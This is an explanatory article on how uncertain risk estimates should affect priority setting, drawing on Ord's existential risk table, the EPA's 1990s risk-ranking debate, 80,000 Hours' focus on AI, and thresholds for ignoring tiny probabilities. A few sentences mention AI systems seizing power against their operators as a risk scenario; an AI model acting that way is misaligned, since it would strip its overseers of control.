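# Uncertain risk estimates and whether low-rated risks should be ignored

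## What a risk rating is and what its margin of error means

A risk rating is an estimate of how likely or how harmful a risk is, used to rank it against others. Governments, health commissions and charitable foundations face more threats than they can pay to reduce, so they rate them and usually work on the top few. Estimates of rare disasters can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so a risk near the bottom of a list may belong near the top. People disagree on what to do about this. Some would fund the highest-rated risks first despite this uncertainty, and some would treat very small risks as zero. Others would follow expected value and pay for studies that could change the choice, or would keep a little effort on every serious risk. All of them need to know what a rating measures and how far off it might be.

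### From a rating to a budget

A usable risk rating must specify an event and a deadline. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that experts' predictions were often too vague to check, so he tied each forecast to an objective measure and a date. The rating depends on both the event and the deadline. In a project Tetlock has since joined, AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5 percent.

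To combine likelihood with harm, analysts usually take the expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, says that a 1 percent chance of human extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths, which is 1 percent of a world population of about 8 billion. The 80 million is an average over one case in which everyone dies and ninety-nine in which this cause kills no one, not a likely death toll.

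Ranking risks by expected harm shows their order but not how far apart they are. Two neighbours on the list may differ by a tenth or by a factor of a thousand. The ranking becomes a budget when someone funds only the top few risks or divides money in proportion to the ratings. William Reilly, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote in *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991), an issue of EPA Journal on the American debate about ranking environmental risks, that principles of risk reduction were already guiding the agency's budget decisions.

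### Ord's table

The best-known modern list of this kind is in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). It covers existential catastrophes, which Ord defines as events that destroy humanity's long-term potential through extinction, unrecoverable collapse or permanent dystopia. Five of its rows serve as a running example. The last column gives the base-10 logarithm of each probability, which makes the gaps between them easier to see.

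| Risk | Ord's estimate for the next century | Log10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | −1 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | −1.5 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | −3 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6 |

Each step on the log scale is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, and the top and bottom rows are five steps apart. Every row concerns the same kind of outcome, so sorting by probability is close to sorting by expected harm from that outcome. The ranking leaves out other outcomes, such as a nuclear war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild.

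The numbers have very different origins. In *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that he got the AI figure by multiplying two judgements, an about 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and an about 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. The asteroid figure starts from astronomers' counts, but Ord still had to guess what would happen after an impact, and he called every figure in the table his own subjective estimate. The estimates also assume that the world responds to the risks. Ord put the total risk for the century at one in six, but at about one in three if the world keeps mostly ignoring the problem. Cutting work on a risk because of its rating in this table would therefore remove part of what keeps that rating down.

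Ord attached a margin of error, the range within which the true size of a risk plausibly lies given how the estimate was made. In his caption, he asks readers to treat the figures as the right order of magnitude and adds that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Michael Aird, a researcher who admired the book, found that surprisingly precise. He suspected that uncertainty of whole orders of magnitude may remain appropriate even after a decade of study. He also noticed that the uncertainty is lopsided for the largest risks, because an estimate of 1 in 10 can be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low. And he could not tell whether "unaligned AI" covers systems that seize power against their operators' wishes, systems that obey a malicious operator, or several other scenarios. A rating can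 therefore be wrong for a reader who has different events in mind from the estimator.

A commenter on Aird's post worked out where the 3 may come from. On a log scale, the halfway point between two powers of ten is the square root of ten, about 3.2, so a figure correctly rounded to the nearest power of ten is within a factor of about 3 of the unrounded one. On this account, "the right order of magnitude" and "a factor of 3 either way" mean the same thing. The commenter also asked what an error could mean for a one-off event, since nobody can run the century many times. The suggested answer was that the margin describes how far new information might change Ord's estimate. That definition is workable, but it makes the margin another judgement by the person who made the estimate. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026) goes further and says that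 such probabilities are "not the result of a validated model or method". If so, there is no procedure from which to calculate a margin.

Estimates differ even for the asteroid row, the best-measured of the five. indy100's *Scientists warn humanity has a '1 in 6' change of dying out* gives Ord's 1 in a million alongside a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti, who put the chance of an extinction-level hit in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. The two men were probably counting different things, since Ord's row includes comets and collapses short of extinction. Even so, someone ranking risks would enter a figure about 300 times higher if they used Ord's number instead of Salotti's.

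In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord judged that since he made the table, the risk from climate change had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. He gave no new figures, because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and "none of them have moved that far". Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last US–Russian arms treaty and a collapse in funding for work on nuclear peace were together not enough to raise his nuclear estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. In the late 2025 interview *#131 Toby Ord*, he still named AI as the largest risk at the moment.

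### A big risk is not always a good buy

Ord's table measures the size of each risk. As Aird pointed out, it does not show how tractable each problem is or how many people already work on it. Anyone setting a budget also needs to know how much a given amount of money would reduce each risk, and the largest risk may not be the one that money reduces most. Suppose that $10 million would cut a 1 in 1,000 risk by a hundredth, or a 1 in 10,000 risk by half. Spending it on the larger risk would remove 1 chance in 100,000, while spending it on the smaller risk would remove 1 in 20,000, which is five times as much.

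Risk assessors have long considered how far a risk can be reduced as well as how serious it is. John Graham, a risk analyst at Harvard, wrote in EPA Journal in 1991 that the agency had asked its scientists which risks were the most serious and which it could reduce most efficiently. UA.News' *AI and nuclear war could lead to the extinction of humanity* reports that a health commission convened by *The Lancet* modelled how many years of healthy life could be lost to each threat. The commission listed only the seventeen threats for which the losses were large and there was some opportunity to intervene.

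A study can teach a great deal about a risk even when the risk is small and nobody knows how to reduce it, as with large asteroids. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of a hit by an asteroid 10 kilometres across is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. Astronomers searched the sky, found what they believe are all four asteroids of that size in near-Earth orbits, and plotted their paths. Finding that none will hit in the next hundred years lowered the estimate for this century about a hundredfold. Spending on deflection would have achieved almost nothing against these asteroids, because none of the methods under discussion works at that size.

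The survey showed that the danger this century had been lower all along, but it did not make the Earth any safer from those four asteroids. Ord made the same distinction about climate change in his 2024 talk. Cuts in emissions lowered the risk itself. The UN's climate panel narrowed its likely range for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the extreme cases had been less likely than people feared. Both changes lower the rating, but only the emission cuts changed the climate's future. A study can still be worth funding, because it can redirect money that would otherwise be misspent.

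### Two meanings of "within the margin of error"

People who dismiss a low-rated risk often say it is within the margin of error. The phrase has two meanings that support different conclusions.

A margin of error can include zero, which means that nobody can tell the risk from zero. The *Errata* for Ord's book *The Precipice*, for example, gives a best guess of 0 to 0.005 percent per century for natural extinction risk, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted. The range starts at zero because a record of survival cannot rule zero out. Ord usually illustrates the reasoning with the roughly 2,000 centuries *Homo sapiens* has existed. At a risk of 1 percent per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about 2 in a billion, so the record rules out 1 percent. At 0.005 percent, or 1 in 20,000, the chance would be about 90 percent, and at zero it would be 100 percent, so we would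 expect to have survived in either case. But a range that includes zero is not an estimate of zero. If every value from 0 to 1 in 20,000 were equally plausible, the average would be 1 in 40,000, which is the figure to use in calculating an expected value.

A large margin of error can also mean that nobody can tell which of two risks is larger. If Ord's figures for nuclear war and supervolcanoes could each be off by a factor of ten either way, the figure for nuclear war ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the figure for supervolcanoes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Neither range comes near zero, so both risks are clearly real, but the ranges overlap by a whole order of magnitude, so supervolcanoes could be the larger risk.

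Neither condition implies the other. For example, the natural extinction risk above may be zero, but it still ranks securely below a risk of 1 in 10. Someone deciding whether a risk deserves any money has reason to ask whether it can be distinguished from zero, but the choice of which of two risks to fund first depends on how much their estimates overlap.

### Peanut butter and apple juice

Adam Finkel, then a fellow at the research institute Resources for the Future, gave an example of overlapping risk estimates in the same issue of EPA Journal. Bruce Ames, who compared natural with synthetic carcinogens, had looked at aflatoxin, a natural poison found in peanut butter, and Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. He concluded that the aflatoxin in a daily ration of peanut butter was 18 times as risky as the Alar in a daily ration of apple juice. Finkel allowed for some of the main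 uncertainties in how toxic the two substances are and how much of each people consume. He found that a randomly chosen consumer could be 90 percent sure only that the cancer risk from peanut butter was between 30 times smaller and 300 times larger than the risk from apple juice. He estimated a one in three chance that apple juice was the riskier of the two.

Finkel did not print the calculation, but his figures are consistent with each other. On a log10 scale, where zero means the two risks are equal, 300 times more is +2.48 and 30 times less is −1.48, so the midpoint is 0.5. If the error follows a normal curve, a 90 percent range extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the midpoint. Half the width of the range is 1.98, and dividing that by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of 1.2. Zero is therefore 0.5/1.2, or 0.42, standard deviations below the midpoint, and about 34 percent of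 a normal curve lies below that point.

The midpoint of 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of about 3, well below Ames's figure of 18. Ames's figure is still well within Finkel's range, and Finkel said it was not wrong. If the range had the same spread but were centred on 18, the chance of a reversal would be about 15 percent. The wide margin therefore explains only part of Finkel's one-in-three chance. The rest comes from his central estimate, which is much closer to equality than Ames's.

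### The chance that two risks are in the wrong order

The same arithmetic works for any pair. Take the log10 of each estimate and call the gap between them *d*. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the standard deviations of the two errors on the same scale. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, and nothing else is known about the two risks, then

chance of a wrong order = Φ( −*d* / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) )

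where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *x*. Finkel estimated the ratio directly, so his 1.2 already stands for the whole square root.

For nuclear war and supervolcanoes in Ord's table, *d* is 1. Ord published no standard deviations, so the errors below are assumptions. Here, an error of "a factor of 10" means that one standard deviation is a factor of 10, so the estimate has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 10 of the truth.

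| Assumed error | Chance that supervolcanoes are the bigger risk |
|---|---|
| Factor of 3 for both | 7% |
| Factor of 10 for nuclear war, 3 for supervolcanoes | 18% |
| Factor of 10 for both | 24% |
| Factor of 100 for both | 36% |

The unequal case on the second line is perhaps the most realistic. Geologists can at least estimate that the largest eruptions happen about once in 800,000 years. For nuclear war, Ord knows of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would lead to human extinction, so his 1 in 1,000 is largely a judgement about what scientists may have missed. Geological figures can also be misreported. The first printings of Ord's book, The Precipice, gave the eruption rate as once in 80,000 years, a tenfold error that was later corrected. Ord had worked from the right figure, so the error did not affect the table.

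If the errors are not biased in one direction, the chance of a wrong order stays below 50 percent no matter how large the errors are. The formula works poorly for the top of Ord's table, because a normal curve centered on 1 in 10 with an error of a factor of 10 would put a sixth of its weight on probabilities above 1.

Errors that two estimates share make their order more reliable than the formula suggests. If one pessimistic person made both estimates, the pessimism raises both and doesn't change the gap between them. An ecologist in the 1991 debate relied on something like this in arguing that setting priorities requires only relative risks, which are much easier to assess than absolute ones. Subtracting 2*rs*₁*s*₂ under the square root accounts for shared errors, where *r* is the correlation between the errors. With an error of a factor of 10 for both risks and a correlation of one half,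 the 24 percent falls to 16. This helps most when the same method produced both numbers. It helps less with an eruption rate from geology and a hunch about nuclear war, which share little besides the person who wrote them down.

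## The case for dealing with the highest-rated risks first

The highest-first rule is to spend on the top-rated risks before any others. Its defenders can accept that ratings are often badly wrong. They only have to show that the ranking is more accurate than a random one and give a reason to concentrate money instead of spreading it as a precaution.

### Why a small budget might go to one risk

In EPA Journal in 1991, Steve Symms, a senator from Idaho, argued for dealing with the highest-rated risks first by comparing risks to loans. A person with several loans pays the least by first paying off the one with the highest interest rate. If one loan charges 20 percent and another 5 percent, each $100 paid towards the first saves $20 a year and each $100 paid towards the second saves $5. Later payments save as much as earlier ones, so it never helps to divide the money between the loans before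 the first is paid off.

The same holds for risks if each unit of money does equal good however much someone has already spent. Call the harm that one unit prevents *b*₁ for the first risk, *b*₂ for the second and so on, and call the sums spent *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. The total harm prevented is

*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

and for a fixed budget it is largest when all the money goes to the risk with the largest *b*. Nobody knows the true values of *b*. But the expected total is the same sum with the average of each *b* in its place, so the best choice is still a single risk. Splitting the budget makes a complete failure less likely, at the price of preventing less harm on average.

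A ranking can be quite unreliable and still be worth following. Suppose two risks have a one in three chance of being in the wrong order, as Finkel estimated for peanut butter and apple juice, and $1 million saves three lives if spent on reducing the larger risk and one if spent on the smaller. Spending it all on the higher-rated risk then saves 2.3 lives on average, while splitting it evenly saves 2.

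The calculation changes if the lower-rated risk could turn out to be enormous. If $1 million spent on it would save thirty lives in the one case in three where it is the larger risk, and about one life otherwise, the spending would save 10.7 lives on average. Under the equal-returns argument, all the money would still go to one risk, but it would be the one that is probably smaller.

A small donor can assume equal returns more safely than a government can. A gift of $1 million is unlikely to use up the best opportunities to reduce pandemic risk. The EPA had more than $6 billion to spend in 1991, enough to run into diminishing returns, where each further dollar achieves less than the one before.

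Very small sums can have the opposite problem. In *Not by Risk Alone*, a 1992 law journal note on the EPA's research budget, Shifrin warned that a programme with too little money to produce significant results might as well have none. The agency had asked for $11.3 million for research on preventing pollution, less than the cost of cleaning up one failed recycling plant. Cutting every programme by the same percentage makes this worse, because it may leave the lowest priorities with too little to achieve anything. Where the first dollars do less than later ones, the case for concentrating money is stronger than it is for Symms's loans.

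Attention is limited too, and a great many things might be dangerous. Nancy Kim, a health official in New York State, wrote in EPA Journal that about 10 million chemicals had registry numbers and roughly 70,000 were in commercial use. Fewer than 10,000 had any data on health effects, and about 100 had direct data from humans. *Getting Our Priorities Straight* (Driesen 2001) recounts that in 1972 Congress told the EPA to list toxic water pollutants and regulate them within 90 days. The agency listed nine over several years, partly because it lacked data on the rest.

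A participant in an online debate about sudden leaps in AI ability argued that the scenarios in which early human-level systems make such a leap would deserve little attention if their combined probability were only 1 percent. Even with higher stakes, they would have to wait because too many likelier and urgent problems remain unaddressed. By this reasoning, the scenarios would still be worth working on if there were fewer such problems.

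One reply was that small risks add up. Ten independent risks of 1 percent each give a 9.6 percent chance that at least one of them happens, so ignoring each one because it is small means ignoring a large combined risk. Another part of the reply was that money may not be so scarce. A hundred times the budget of one research institute then working on the problem would have been $175 million, or 54 cents per American. That is a good answer about national budgets, but it helps less with the time of a few dozen specialists, because the extra money could not quickly produce many more of them.

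### How the EPA came to rank its problems

The EPA began to move towards the highest-first rule in the mid-1980s, when Congress was expanding its duties faster than its budget. Al Alm, then its deputy administrator, recalled in EPA Journal that a 1984 overhaul of the hazardous waste law required large increases in staff and spending. He had to make cuts elsewhere to provide them, but had no procedure for choosing what to cut. He asked the agency's policy office to study how it could set priorities by risk. The staff found that many programmes' funding was far out of line with the risks they addressed, but other managers had played no part in the study and felt no commitment to its results.

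The agency then had senior managers from across its programmes do the ranking. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, came out in February 1987. They ranked problems separately for cancer, other illness, ecological damage and losses of welfare such as damage to property, because there was no accepted way to add these together. They concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched estimated risk.

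Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists and engineers, to check the rankings. A committee of 39 produced *Reducing Risk* in September 1990. The report sorted ecological problems into three bands of risk but did not rank them within each band. The high band included habitat destruction, species extinction, ozone depletion and climate change, while the low band included oil spills and groundwater pollution. The report also listed indoor air pollution among four high risks to human health.

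The public rated the risks differently. In a 1990 poll, about two-thirds of Americans called hazardous waste sites a very serious problem, while indoor air pollution ranked near the bottom.

By 1991 the slogan for this idea was "worst first". Don Ritter, a Pennsylvania congressman, wrote that Reilly wanted the agency to take this approach, and Ritter supported it too. According to Shifrin, President Bush promised in his budget message that February to use risk in budgeting for health and safety, and a proposed Ritter amendment would have applied the method to environmental research.

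### How rough an order can be

EPA Journal ran two forums on the policy in its March/April 1991 issue, one on whether to set priorities by risk and the other on whether anyone knew enough to do it. Thomas, by then out of office, argued that a general comparative ranking was enough. Scientific precision was generally out of reach, and he saw the decision as a management one, with science as one input. He added that treating everything as a priority amounts to having no priorities.

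Mark Harwell, an ecologist who had worked on the board's ranking, held that setting priorities requires knowing only relative risks. He and his colleagues divided the environment into types of ecosystem and human impacts into types of stress. For each pair, they estimated how widespread the stress was, how much damage it did and how long recovery would take. Harwell admitted that no one could say exactly where climate change would do the most harm, but he was confident that it was a far larger ecological risk than warm water from power stations and factories.

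When two problems are rated very far apart, the higher-rated one is probably larger, even if both ratings are very uncertain. Suppose that each rating has an independent error whose standard deviation is a factor of ten. A problem rated a thousand times smaller than another then has only about a 2 percent chance of being the larger one. If the ratings differ by a factor of three, the chance is 37 percent. Ratings this uncertain are therefore good enough for sorting problems into broad bands, but not for ranking them from 1 to 30.

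However, the last problem to get money and the first to miss out often have similar ratings, so the margin of error matters most at that cutoff. It also matters at the bottom of a long list. If sixty problems each have a 1.7 percent chance of being larger than the top one, then on average about one of them is larger, and nobody knows which.

The ratings must also measure the same thing. Warner North, a risk consultant, pointed out in EPA Journal that the EPA's cancer figures were plausible upper limits, extrapolated from animals given high doses, and that the true risk could be zero. Estimates of road deaths, by contrast, came from extensive statistics. Ranking an upper limit against an ordinary estimate tends to place the poorly understood risk too high.

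Paul Deisler, a retired Shell official, thought a ranking was useful even if the next research paper might overturn it. He compared it to a weather report, which people use as interim guidance without taking it as a guarantee. But he saw that scientists may know too little about some problems to rank them. He did not want those problems put last by default. He thought they should be marked as needing more information, and that managers should set their priority on other grounds, such as urgency and feasibility.

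The Science Advisory Board made a similar allowance. It advised treating some widespread, long-lasting problems as relatively high risks despite incomplete data, and regarding the cost of reducing them as a kind of insurance premium. These are large concessions, since Deisler's version of the rule requires evidence that a risk is small before it can be given low priority.

### Risks left off the short list

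Lawrie Mott, a scientist at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, opposed the whole approach. She expected ranking to turn quickly into triage, in which the top three, five or ten issues would get attention and money and the others would be neglected. She wrote that the country should look for more resources if it had too few for all the problems.

John Graham, the Harvard risk analyst, answered that the public had not offered unlimited money. Environmental spending competed with education, AIDS research, traffic safety and much else. Peter Guerrero of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the EPA's budget had been essentially level for a decade. Mott was asking for money that Congress had shown little sign of providing. Refusing to rank risks would not have produced that money, so some problems would still have been underfunded,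 with less thought given to which ones.

Her prediction about the unlisted risks is harder to answer. Driesen distinguishes three meanings of setting priorities: putting tasks in order with the aim of doing them all, choosing some tasks and leaving the rest undone, and giving some tasks more resources than others. "Worst first" sounds like the first of these. Gilbert Omenn, a public health dean who supported ranking, took it that way and wanted the public to see that the agency could move on to other serious problems once it had reduced the earlier ones.

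Dealing with the highest-rated item first works for loans, which disappear once they are paid off. But air pollution and climate change need work for decades. If the budget stays level, the risks at the top of the list may never be resolved, and a risk ranked twentieth would then never be addressed.

Bernard Goldstein, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on risk assessment, also warned against ranking by measured risk. It favours existing problems, which analysts can quantify, over work that prevents new ones. His example was cheap laboratory tests that lead a manufacturer to drop a chemical before it reaches the market. Those tests grew out of long basic research into how cancers start, and he feared that budgets based on measured risks would displace such research.

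### From the largest risk to the largest reduction per dollar

Several supporters of ranking by risk did not think money should simply follow the ranking, because the largest risk is not always the cheapest to reduce. Alm made that point. Finkel called even the best ranking a vain exercise unless the agency was willing to control small risks when the solution was cheap and to keep looking for ways to reduce large risks that seemed intractable.

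Symms's own analogy supports the same conclusion. A borrower ranks loans by interest rate, regardless of their size, because the rate determines how much each dollar of repayment saves. The equivalent measure for a risk is the harm that each dollar prevents. Symms began by praising the "highest risk first" approach but ended by quoting the board's advice to favour whatever reduces the most risk at the lowest overall cost. The first of the board's ten recommendations also concerned opportunities for the greatest risk reduction rather than the greatest risks.

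Ranking risks by the harm that a dollar prevents removes the simplest objection to the highest-first rule, because a low-rated risk with a cheap remedy can come first. The margin of error remains, because the harm a dollar prevents is the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that the dollar removes. If the estimate of the size is a hundred times too low, the estimate of the harm prevented will be too.

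The second factor, the share of each risk that a dollar removes, is also uncertain. Errors of a factor of ten in both ratings gave a 24 percent chance that nuclear war and supervolcanoes were in the wrong order. For two options whose estimated returns are also ten times apart, adding errors of a factor of ten in the share removed from each risk raises that chance to 31 percent.

Finkel complained that false precision was widespread in estimates of what regulation costs, and Frank Mirer, a toxicologist at the United Auto Workers union, called the record of such estimates an abject failure. The top item on a list of noisy estimates also tends to be overestimated, whether the list ranks risks or returns, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

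The result also depends on what counts as harm. Driesen criticises Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor who later joined the Supreme Court, for judging regulations by dollars per life saved, a measure that leaves out avoided illness and damage to ecosystems. A programme that mainly prevents illness would look like poor value by that measure, even if the numbers were accurate.

### What became of "worst first"

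The rankings were meant to guide the reallocation of money, but ranking spread much further than reallocation did. Alm judged that *Unfinished Business* had limited impact on the agency's priorities. Konisky (2001), in *Over a Decade of Comparative Risk Analysis*, agrees that it did not lead to an immediate shift of resources. But by the time he wrote, all ten of the EPA's regional offices and more than thirty states and municipalities had completed their own rankings.

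No two of these projects used exactly the same list of problems. Some differences reflected local concerns, such as feedlots in Minnesota and valley fever in Arizona. Others came from how each project divided the subject. The EPA had treated outdoor air pollution as three problems, while Vermont treated it as one. A danger can therefore rank lower because it has been split into several entries, even though the total harm is the same.

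Driesen notes that Congress attached conditions to spending bills that forbade work on climate change, a problem that the EPA and its advisory board ranked high. *Worst Things First?*, a book on the controversy, describes strong political and social resistance to setting environmental priorities by risk assessment alone. It also reports surprising limits to quantitative risk assessment as a tool for fine-tuning policy. One would expect such limits if rankings can separate the highest risks from the lowest but not risks that are ranked close together.

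The policy's limited effect on budgets is weak evidence about the rule, because the agency was never free to move its money to the highest-rated risks and see what happened.

### 80,000 Hours bets on AI

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 while still covering others, such as pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming. In March 2025 it announced that its new work would concentrate on AI.

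80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives reasons for concentrating on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. AGI might arrive soon, few people were working on its dangers, and there was a chance to influence the outcome before laws and norms settled. The organisation also said it lacked the staff to cover AI safety well and wanted to do that first.

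The organisation cut some of its work outside AI more than the rest. It kept jobs in other fields on its job board, though with a higher bar, because listing them took little away from AI. It expected to publish almost no new articles on other subjects, because writers could spend that time on AI. It left old articles online and kept other dangers in scope where AI made them worse. It acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" and that the areas it left would become more neglected.

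Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, raised several objections. A commenter called Rockwell told 80,000 Hours that a broad advice service with thirteen years of trust behind it would be hard to replace, and proposed a separate organisation for AI. She added that if powerful AI was only five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to be doing their best work now. Cody Fenwick, replying for 80,000 Hours, agreed that this work mattered but said the decision was about where the organisation could best put its next efforts. His reply applies the equal-returns argument to one small part of a larger effort.

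Another commenter, zdgroff, worked on AI full-time but still objected that the top cause was too uncertain for a central organisation to commit to it entirely. Ord's ranking of risks, for example, might be wrong. He rated unaligned AI about three times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as engineered pandemics. If each estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of 3 and the errors are independent, there is about a 24 percent chance that engineered pandemics are the larger risk.

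A small donor could accept those odds and still give everything to AI. But zdgroff argued that organisations like 80,000 Hours influence a whole community. If thousands of people follow 80,000 Hours' advice, its choice directs far more resources than its own budget, and the assumption of equal returns becomes harder to defend. He also cited a survey in which about 30 percent of people in the movement said they would not have joined if it had not focused on their top cause.

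Arden Koehler, who leads the organisation's website, accepted that the change might shrink its audience but thought it worthwhile because careers differ so much in how much good they do. When a critic said that 80,000 Hours was now treating the comparison of causes as finished, Koehler replied that organisations have always had to aim at intermediate goals on the way to doing good.

A commenter called untanglerfish asked the organisation to commit to returning to the broader approach if AI investment or progress fell below a stated level by 2030. The organisation had said only that it planned to identify signs that it was going wrong, and that it would set a reasonably high threshold for changing course.

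80,000 Hours has since moved part of its forecast later. Until January 2026, the announcement on its website referred to AGI by 2030, but the organization has changed this to "within the next decade". It now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. In May 2026 Benjamin Todd, who wrote its new career guide, told Qureshi (2026) that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, because a new graduate and a senior official have very different opportunities to act.

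As of 2026, 80,000 Hours still describes the dangers of advanced AI, including AI systems trying to seize power and AI-assisted biological attacks, as the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". A delay of a few years weakens the argument from urgency, but it would overturn the ranking only if that margin were much narrower than the organisation believes.

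## The case for treating very small risks as zero

Under the highest-first rule, a low-rated risk may still get money after higher-rated risks are funded. A harsher policy, called discounting small probabilities, treats any probability below some threshold as zero when making decisions, so a risk below the threshold gets nothing no matter how much harm it could do.

People set the threshold in two ways. A size threshold excludes any probability below a fixed number, such as one in a million, even if that probability is known exactly. A reliability threshold excludes any probability smaller than the error in measuring it. A ticket in a fair lottery with 100 million tickets fails a size threshold of one in a million but passes a reliability threshold, because the odds are known exactly. A guess that some new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster passes the same size threshold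 but fails a reliability threshold, because the guess could easily be wrong by more than 1 in 1,000.

### One in a million

Regulators call a risk *de minimis* if it is too small to deserve their attention. The phrase comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk* puts the level that the EPA and the Food and Drug Administration often use at one extra chance in a million of an adverse effect over a 70-year lifetime. An agency needs a quick way to set aside most of the tens of thousands of chemicals in commercial use, and a threshold provides one. If the agency's cancer figures are upper limits, as Warner North said of the EPA's, many of the risks it drops are even smaller than estimated.

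No one has settled how small a risk must be to be treated as zero. Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, mention proposals as high as 1 in 10,000, while the philosopher Martin Peterson thought no one doubted that a lifetime risk of 1 in a trillion was negligible. Peterson saw no reason to ignore a risk of one in a million but not a slightly larger one, so he proposed a vague limit. Others apply the threshold to expected harm instead of probability.

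The agencies' figure is a risk to each person, while Ord's one in a million for asteroids and comets is a single chance that everyone shares. A chemical that gave each of roughly 340 million Americans an extra one-in-a-million chance of cancer would cause about 340 cases over 70 years, or five a year. Across 8 billion people, either kind of risk has an expected toll of about 8,000, but the chemical would almost certainly harm thousands of people and the asteroid would almost certainly harm nobody. A threshold that suits chemicals is therefore a poor guide to which rare catastrophes to ignore.

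### Long shots with enormous prizes

Philosophers who want a threshold worry instead that if expected value decides everything, a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss can dictate every choice. Petra Kosonen (2025), in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, compares a charity that saves one person for certain with one that has a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. The long shot saves ten people on average, so expected value favours it, although the donor can be practically certain that it will save no one. Philosophers call this preference for the long shot fanaticism. In a related puzzle, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a wallet containing $1 and promises to bring back $1 billion tomorrow. By expected value, anyone who gives the promise more than a one in a billion chance should hand over the wallet, and the stranger can always promise more to someone more sceptical.

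The oldest example is a coin game that Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, according to *The St. Petersburg Paradox* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the total is infinite. Yet three players in four win $4 or less. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) traces the idea of counting very small probabilities as zero to a suggestion Bernoulli made in a 1714 letter.

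Two modern philosophers have revived his answer. Nicholas Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that a rational person need not take account of outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, an essay from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, explains his reasoning by comparing it to a building plan, which may specify a board 10.5 centimetres wide with a tolerance of 2 millimetres either way. Smith thinks any rule for practical life needs such a tolerance. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), stresses that people live only once. Someone who always follows expected value may be very likely to end up poor and close to death, with no further lives in which the rare win could make up for it.

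Monton would pay $50 to play Bernoulli's game, which amounts to counting the first fifty flips and ignoring the rest. The chance of a run that long is about 1 in a quadrillion, so his threshold is around a billion times lower than the agencies' one in a million. Every estimate in Ord's table is far above it, and so is Salotti's 1 in 300 million for an asteroid. A summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* reports that she also rejects the argument that existential risks are unlikely enough to ignore, even for people who discount small probabilities. People can therefore avoid Pascal's mugging without ignoring the risks that governments and foundations rank.

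### Cutting a risk into slices

Whether a risk falls below a size threshold also depends on how people divide it up. A thousand independent risks of 1 in 100,000 add up to about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them happens. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude all thousand if they were listed separately, but not if they were combined into a single item. Splitting a problem into several entries can therefore remove it altogether under a threshold, while in a ranking it would only move the problem down the list.

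In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis uses crossing the road to show how small risks add up. He estimates that not looking both ways adds about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury per crossing. Someone who crossed this way once a day for sixty years would have about a 16 percent chance of serious injury. Lewis suggests that a risk should count if it reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. That is a sensible fix, but people can still disagree about which ways are reasonable.

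Lundgren and Stefánsson turn the slicing problem into a dilemma. A risk can be negligible for each town but almost certain to kill someone across the whole country. If each town decides for itself, every town will ignore the risk, even though someone will almost certainly die. If someone decides for the whole country, the calculation must include everyone the risk will ever affect and other risks added later. A regulator assessing a new chemical would then have to predict which other chemicals will follow it, which is impossible and defeats the threshold's purpose of saving work.

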